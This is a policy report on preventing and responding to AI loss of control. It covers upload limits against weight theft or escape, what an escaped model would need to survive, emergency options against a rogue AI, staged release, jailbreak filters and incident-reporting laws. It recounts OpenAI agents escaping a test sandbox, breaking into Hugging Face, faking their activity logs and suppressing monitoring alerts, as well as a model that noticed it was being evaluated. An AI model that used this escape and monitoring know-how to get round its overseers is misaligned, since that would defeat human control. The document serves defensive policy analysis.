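Weights are much larger than most of what leaves a developer's computers. That gives defenders a simple way to slow down a thief or an escaping model, by limiting how fast data can leave:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A byte contains eight bits, so one terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits. Copying it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, which many offices have, and 800,000 seconds (a little over nine days) at 10 megabits per second.

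In July 2026, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after a monitoring tool alerted them. The last column shows how much of a terabyte of data could have been transferred out in that time.

| Upload limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Copied after 5½ hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | All of it |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 25% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.5% |

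A thief with 2.5 percent of the weights can't run the model. So the limit gives staff time to interrupt a theft that would otherwise be over before anyone reacted, as long as something alerts them. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, slightly longer than the nine days the slowest copy would take. But a developer can detect the theft sooner by counting how much data each machine sends. An alarm set at 50 gigabytes would go off after about 11 hours, with 95 percent of the weights not yet copied.

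The limit on outgoing data has to be based on the smallest useful copy of the weights. Developers can often compress weights to a quarter of their size with a modest loss of quality, and transferring a copy that small would take 2.3 days. The limit also has to cover all outgoing connections together, because a hundred connections at 10 megabits per second each add up to a gigabit per second. It should work even if the AI controls some of the company's software, since OpenAI's agents have suppressed monitoring alerts. A limit built into separate network equipment would be harder for an agent to change.

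Limiting outgoing traffic also restricts legitimate use. Ten megabits per second carries about 200,000 six-letter words a second, which is plenty for a small text service but far too little for a popular one, let alone for video. A large developer therefore needs to keep the machines that store weights apart from those that deliver answers, and to inspect or count what passes between them. Its engineers also need approval before moving weights between data centres. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic in this way.

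Upload limits don't stop an employee from carrying weights out on a disk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and co-authors at RAND, an American research institute, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, including bribery and break-ins. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely guarded systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, recommends that governments help strengthen the security of weights. California already requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

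### What an escaped model would need to survive

A model outside its developer's control would still need hardware to run on. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year for one copy running nonstop. A thousand copies would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. The larger Qwen model needs hardware that rents for $5 to $8 an hour, and hardware for the most capable closed models probably costs a good deal more.

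An escaped model would therefore need income to rent computers, or it would have to hijack someone else's. Rentals can be traced because cloud companies keep customer records, and the companies can close accounts. The checks that defeated models in RepliBench exist partly to keep out customers with false identities. Hijacked computers are free, but their owners may notice the extra load. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and the model would have to find ones it could also break into. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory.

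These are good reasons to doubt that a single escape would quickly become a catastrophe, but they are weaker as a long-term defence. A model that can do useful office work could easily earn $2 an hour if somebody paid it, so the main barrier is opening accounts under a false name, and AI is getting better at that. The models needed for a given level of ability are also getting smaller. Household devices have no rental fee and nobody monitors them, although a model small enough for an Android TV box can do much less than one that fills a rack of servers.

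Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a self-replicating AI system to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about ten after ten days and a thousand after a month. That would leave time to respond early on, provided someone noticed the program while it was running on only a few household devices.

The argument about income also applies only to a model acting alone. A criminal group or government that had stolen the weights would pay for its own hardware, and could run them where no foreign court or cloud company could interfere.

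### Stopping an AI spread across many computers

No single switch turns AI off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Patching the flaw such a system exploited may not be enough. Patches stopped older computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, because those worms relied on flaws chosen in advance. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, however, demonstrated a worm that uses AI to devise a different attack for each machine and runs its model on the computers it has taken over.

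*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, the paper recommends investing in resilience beforehand, so that an AI would have fewer systems to attack.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, assumes an extreme case in which an AI is spreading around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It considers three things the United States might do quickly and without other countries' help.

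The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. Even then, ordinary building materials might protect many computers. The damage to power grids would also leave people less able to fight any models that survived, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

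A second option is to shut down the internet. The United States might manage to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting how networks route traffic to each other would be more effective but would need the cooperation of many companies abroad. Physically disconnecting networks is harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Any of these measures would disrupt banks, hospitals and emergency services. They would slow the AI's spread but not remove it from any computer, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up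 without the internet.

The last option is to release another AI, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and delete its copies. This could be much more precise, but nobody has built such a tool, and it might also get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most.

He deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting power to a particular data centre, which would make more sense against nearly any AI that exists today. Those measures require knowing where the copies are, and perhaps also who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. They identified attribution as a key need before they could shape an international response.

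Anthropic's advice on small replicators is more modest. It wants people to make their systems harder for replicators to infect, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Ordinary computer viruses are already here to stay, and societies live with them at considerable expense.

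### Publishing weights on purpose

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This is usually legal, and it is as hard to reverse as a theft. The developer can take the files off its website, but it can't make anybody delete a copy.

Open release also has large benefits that theft doesn't. Researchers can study the model closely, and companies can use it without sending private data to a supplier. Hugging Face relied on a model it could run itself to investigate the July break-in, and a rule against all open releases would have made that model unavailable.

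Safeguards in an open model have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Developers therefore have to put any lasting control in place before they publish the model, and keeping a dangerous ability out of it may work better than training it to refuse.

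Removing material from the training data may not be enough, though. Suppose a developer's last model scored 30 percent on a hacking test and its new one would score 90 percent. If the developer takes material about cyberattacks out of the training data and the new model scores 80 percent, the removal has cancelled only a sixth of the improvement, and the released model is still far better at hacking than the last one.

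Hacking ability may be unusually hard to remove from a model because much of it is ordinary programming knowledge that customers want. Filtering training data may work better for narrower subjects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training on such text, and filtering barely reduced their general abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

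A developer can also offer a new model on its own computers for a few weeks before publishing the weights. If early users find a serious danger in that time, the developer can still withhold the weights. If someone discovers the danger after publication, the developer can release a safer successor, but anyone who prefers the old model can keep using it.

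## Rules that apply before a model is trained, used or released

Nobody can recall published weights, but a government or the developer can usually apply controls at several earlier points: training, use by the developer's staff, release, a customer's application for access, and each request. An early control can cover every later use, but people know least about the model at that stage. When someone sends a request, the developer can see what they want but has only a moment to decide whether to answer.

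| Point of control | Main requirement in December 2026 | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | EU: notify the Commission of very large models | European Commission | Fine |
| Internal use | California: send the state summaries of the developer's risk assessments | State officials | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Release | EU: test the model and reduce serious risks | European Commission | Fine, restriction or withdrawal |
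| Release | US: give the government early access (voluntary) | A group led by the National Security Agency | No penalty in the order itself |
| Customer access | Company rules: show a legitimate need for the riskiest abilities | The developer | No access |
| Single request | Company rules: pass an automatic filter | The developer's software | A refusal or a weaker model's answer |

### Measuring a model before it exists

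Nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained yet, so lawmakers use its planned size instead. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk* if it is about as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb gives the number:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

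Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the EU's threshold. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, starts at 10²⁶, about eight times as much. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before training, so they know early whether a model will cross either threshold. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's, though they can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size.

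De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that computing power is easy to measure but considers it only a way of choosing which models to examine. Someone still has to test what those models can do. A developer can stay just below a computing-power threshold, better methods get more ability from the same computing power, and later training can add dangerous skills at little cost.

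Neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence to start training an AI model. Some companies have set their own limits. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model with "High" ability in an area such as hacking or biology needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needed them during development too. OpenAI ran the tests and decided whether a model had reached either level.

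### Models that only the developer uses

Most rules start to apply when a model is released. That would have been too late for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running in a test inside OpenAI. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the market, and its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights.

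SB 53 goes a little further. It requires large developers to regularly send California a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the models. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

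The closest thing to a federal check on internal use is the accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed at the White House on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed on deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" for a meeting of an independent board committee.

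The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. It is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, though a state might sue the company for deception if it falsely told the public it had complied. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

OpenAI's outside review illustrates how a voluntary audit can fall short. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. They learned a good deal about the agents but hardly anything about the managers. An auditor with a legal right to see the records from May could have asked why the tests continued.

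### What the EU requires at release

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model's weights against theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework and to send the Commission a report on each new model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show another way that it complies with the law.

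A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

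This arrangement suits fast harms better than ordinary liability does. A developer that releases a model without testing it has already broken the law, so the Commission can act before anyone is hurt and without proving that the model caused a particular loss. But the Commission still has to notice the missing tests, and the 22 months it spent on the TikTok case suggest that it may not be quick.

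### The American order on early access

American policy has changed direction twice. President Biden required frontier developers to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump cancelled the requirement within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed a new order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

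Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was useless to hackers wouldn't be covered.

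A developer that refuses faces no penalty under the order. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. The government finished the details in August but kept them secret. De Mooy points out that nobody outside knows when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or whether a company may release its model when the 30 days end.

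### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

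The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

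The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. These regulations let officials impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation, but nobody had used them to control access to an AI model before. When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the company's computers, so it is far from clear that anything is exported. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, presumably because its supporters doubted that existing law covered it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review also found that the regulations fit the case poorly.

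Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The model was withdrawn only three days after its release. This worked because Anthropic ran the model itself, but it is much less clear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. A review before release would have been less disruptive, because people had begun to rely on the model by 12 June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

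### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI was more cautious after the letter to Anthropic. On 26 June it gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

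Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare. He makes the full argument in the institute's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when a company may release a model, though no single step created a licence. The order on Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

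The case against the label starts with section 3(c), which explicitly rules out a mandatory licence. OpenAI agreed to a request and would have faced no statutory penalty for refusing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the order as ruling out an "FDA for AI" (the FDA is the US agency that approves medicines) while building the test that such an agency would need.

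Conner seems right about how the largest American companies have to behave, but "unpredictable veto" may describe the arrangement better than "licence". An ordinary licence also protects its holder, who knows what to prove and can then sell the product. Anthropic lost the right to offer Fable 5 to foreigners three days after launch, even though the US government had helped test the model's safeguards beforehand.

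An unpredictable veto is a poor deterrent, because developers can't tell which releases it is meant to discourage. De Mooy would fix this with published thresholds, a review deadline after which release goes ahead by default, written reasons and a right of appeal. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want Congress to create a proper framework. Before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous.

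### Who may use a model, and for what

Companies control access in more detail than any government does. Anthropic's two versions are an example of staged release, which gives a dangerous ability first to the people most likely to use it well. This lets defenders look for flaws in their software before most attackers have an equally good tool. In September the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

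Everyone else gets the same underlying model with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. At the June launch, when a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An honest user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none. This makes false alarms less harmful, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them. It deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and the filter it added after the June dispute flags even more routine programming work.

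A filter on single requests is weak if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose it blocks 99 percent of attempts, each independent of the last. Someone who can try 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the company closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. But an attacker with sixty accounts would still get 300 attempts, so the filter depends on the company also checking who its customers are.

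Companies and governments also need to agree on which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak by how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find it. If both sides had accepted such a scale before 12 June, they could at least have used the same criteria to argue about the score.

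Companies sometimes cancel a release. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cited a newspaper report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

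This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue because of a test, and the delay before OpenAI's next model was short. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and made the decision. A competitor with the same results could have gone ahead, and no law in the United States clearly forbade it.

### The bill California didn't pass

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that nearly became law, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance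 every year from 2026. The state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the harms it was meant to prevent were hypothetical. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, even though a smaller model in a risky setting might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability.

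After the attack on Hugging Face, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it in several ways. He may be right, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own initiative and a critical failure of the developer's controls. But these counted only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers was far from causing mass casualties.

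A rule can also cover a model without preventing harm. A shutdown capability would probably have changed little, because OpenAI was already able to stop its tests in June and the staff on call saw no need. The audits might have helped more. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said that they could have started earlier, along with a duty to take further measures against losses of control. An auditor might have found the shared software store that agents used to reach the internet, but only by looking closely at how OpenAI isolated its tests, not by checking the paperwork alone.

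Newsom's spokesperson replied that the criticism ignored SB 53, which the state had designed to be updated as threats changed. Two of the eight members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret their opposition. Khanna prefers a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blames for the incident. Such an institute might well be better than a state law, but Congress hasn't created one. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53.

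### Dangers that tests miss

Before Fable 5's launch, governments, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. They found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks, but Amazon's researchers still found a narrow one.

A clean test result sets only an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 30,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in 10,000, or 10,000 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million requests a day. This limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and models may notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos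 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, but they can't stop someone from downloading a file hosted elsewhere. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with public weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If that gap also held for hacking, a US control that kept an ability from criminals would give defenders roughly three months, or longer if foreign developers held it back too. Three months is long enough to patch a lot of software, so the control would still be useful.

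Governments have few ways to extend that time. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Even within the United States, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

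### The case against acting in advance

Many critics doubt that regulators can foresee the harms of a technology as general as AI. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's support for "permissionless innovation", in which the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but otherwise leave developers alone. Events give the critics some support, since few regulators would have predicted that agents would turn a software store into a message board.

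But a rule can help without naming the harm. Keeping tests away from the internet and stopping them after a serious alert would have helped regardless of what the agents were trying to do. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, because limits on what AI can do tend to restrict useful work and concentrate power in whoever enforces them. They accept that some harms, such as those from nuclear weapons, have no good defence and that restriction is then the only choice.

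Delay also has a cost. If a model is worth $10 million a day to its users, a 30-day review costs them $300 million. The review is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points, but nobody can measure such a chance that precisely. The developer can reduce the cost by running its own tests during the same 30 days and by giving defenders access while everyone else waits.

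After the Anthropic episode, War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued that every unpredictable pause risks pushing customers towards cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as good. On this view, the lack of a procedure caused more trouble than the review itself. The publication proposed a standing review body, which had been deliberately left out of the June order.

Rules that apply in advance can also protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, but 40 percent at one with $50 million. Size thresholds avoid much of this problem. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and few small firms can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

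Thresholds don't help the firms that want to use a restricted model. De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access under the American process and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A small security company without access has to compete with rivals that have it, and has no obvious way to apply. Publishing the criteria would help, though the government would still have to turn some applicants away.

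A government that can hold back a model can also use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access before an election and denies it to the other. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June letter arrived, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. That doesn't prove the order was a punishment, but outsiders have little to check it against because there is no published standard. The Center for American Progress still thinks a president should be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, if the law requires disclosure and lets the developer challenge the restriction in court.

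## Faster incident reports and emergency powers

Governments that dislike controls in advance can instead leave developers free to train and release models, and try to react much sooner when something goes wrong. Before anyone can stop a harmful act, someone has to notice it and tell a person with the power to stop it, who then has to make a decision and have it carried out. Interruption time is the total time these four steps take, and a reporting deadline shortens only the second.

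Prompt reports can also strengthen deterrence, since an authority can't punish an incident it never hears about. They help with repair too, because victims need to know whose AI harmed them.

### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

| Rule | Deadline | What a developer must report | Maximum penalty | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, if it kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
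| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | "Critical safety incidents", with some key definitions matched to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
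| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same events, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | None of its own | Voluntary |

California's deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York's 72 hours start when the developer identifies an incident, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The EU code's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved. The code also calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, while follow-up in California is optional.

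New York amended its law in March, bringing it closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state kept a useful difference by letting its financial regulator consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, a power described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York may therefore be able to fix a gap without passing another law.

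The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost customers and legal trouble. A $1 million fine would give it no financial reason to report, even if the state were certain to find out. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53 also doesn't make the developer liable for the harm itself. In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. If it expected the maximum, it would be better off reporting whenever the chance of getting caught was above about 8 percent.

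### Why the attack on Hugging Face didn't count in California

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The agents' attack didn't fit the law's category for loss of control, which covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", because it hurt nobody physically. It didn't fit the category for catastrophic harm either, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

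A report on deception would have been easier to justify. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test doesn't show a materially higher risk of killing 50 people. Others could reply that agents able to break into a company unprompted make a billion-dollar cyberattack more likely.

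KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave another reason, which was that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company.

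An earlier draft of the bill might have covered the attack. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), late amendments limited some categories to incidents that caused harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee wrote that the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns.

The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is reasonable, since the state's emergency planners don't need to hear about a stolen laptop. But a law on frontier AI should bring to their attention an AI system that breaks into another company on its own.

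### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models, but it's less clear that the EU AI Act required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI products and never adapted it to models. The only category that might fit is serious harm to property, but this seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

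The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, both fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither is binding, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Another problem is that the Act's duties may not apply to models that never reach the market, such as the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that its involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. If OpenAI had used only internal models, it would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

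In another incident in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public store of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. OpenAI didn't report that incident, and it hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. The EU's broader wording produced one report that California didn't get, but the record is still incomplete.

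### A wider definition or a shorter deadline

The choice between a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline hardly mattered in the July attack once OpenAI knew what had happened. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week earlier.

Reports of the earlier warning signs could have been far more useful. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. If the clock had started then, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, one day after the agents obtained their first internal credentials from Hugging Face. The EU code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 2 July, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 30 June. But agents had already reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this at around that time. If that had been reportable,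 even a 15-day deadline would have given the state a month's warning, so the definition of a reportable incident mattered more than the deadline.

LawAI wants California to require developers to report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is hurt. Developers would also report near misses. A company can observe most of these events, so it wouldn't have to guess whether catastrophic risk had increased. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because better methods may soon produce very capable models that fall below SB 53's computing threshold.

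More reports would help only if somebody could act on them. OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and misjudged it. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain" summary, and an official reading one would probably have done no better. LawAI proposes letting the emergency office demand records and testimony, bring in outside experts and warn other developers confidentially. The office can now pass reports to other parts of government but has no clear power to alert a competitor with the same flaw.

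Too many reports could also hide the important ones. Anthropic's first scan of its own transcripts flagged 9.2 million, and a rule requiring a report for every flag would have been useless.

Companies may report more incidents if doing so protects them. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. LawAI suggests similar protection for AI companies, or at least more lenient treatment of those that report everything. This would weaken the penalty for the original carelessness, but a penalty deters little if the authorities rarely learn of the offence.

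California is moving towards a wider definition. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations, published on 18 November, include expanded incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's life (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

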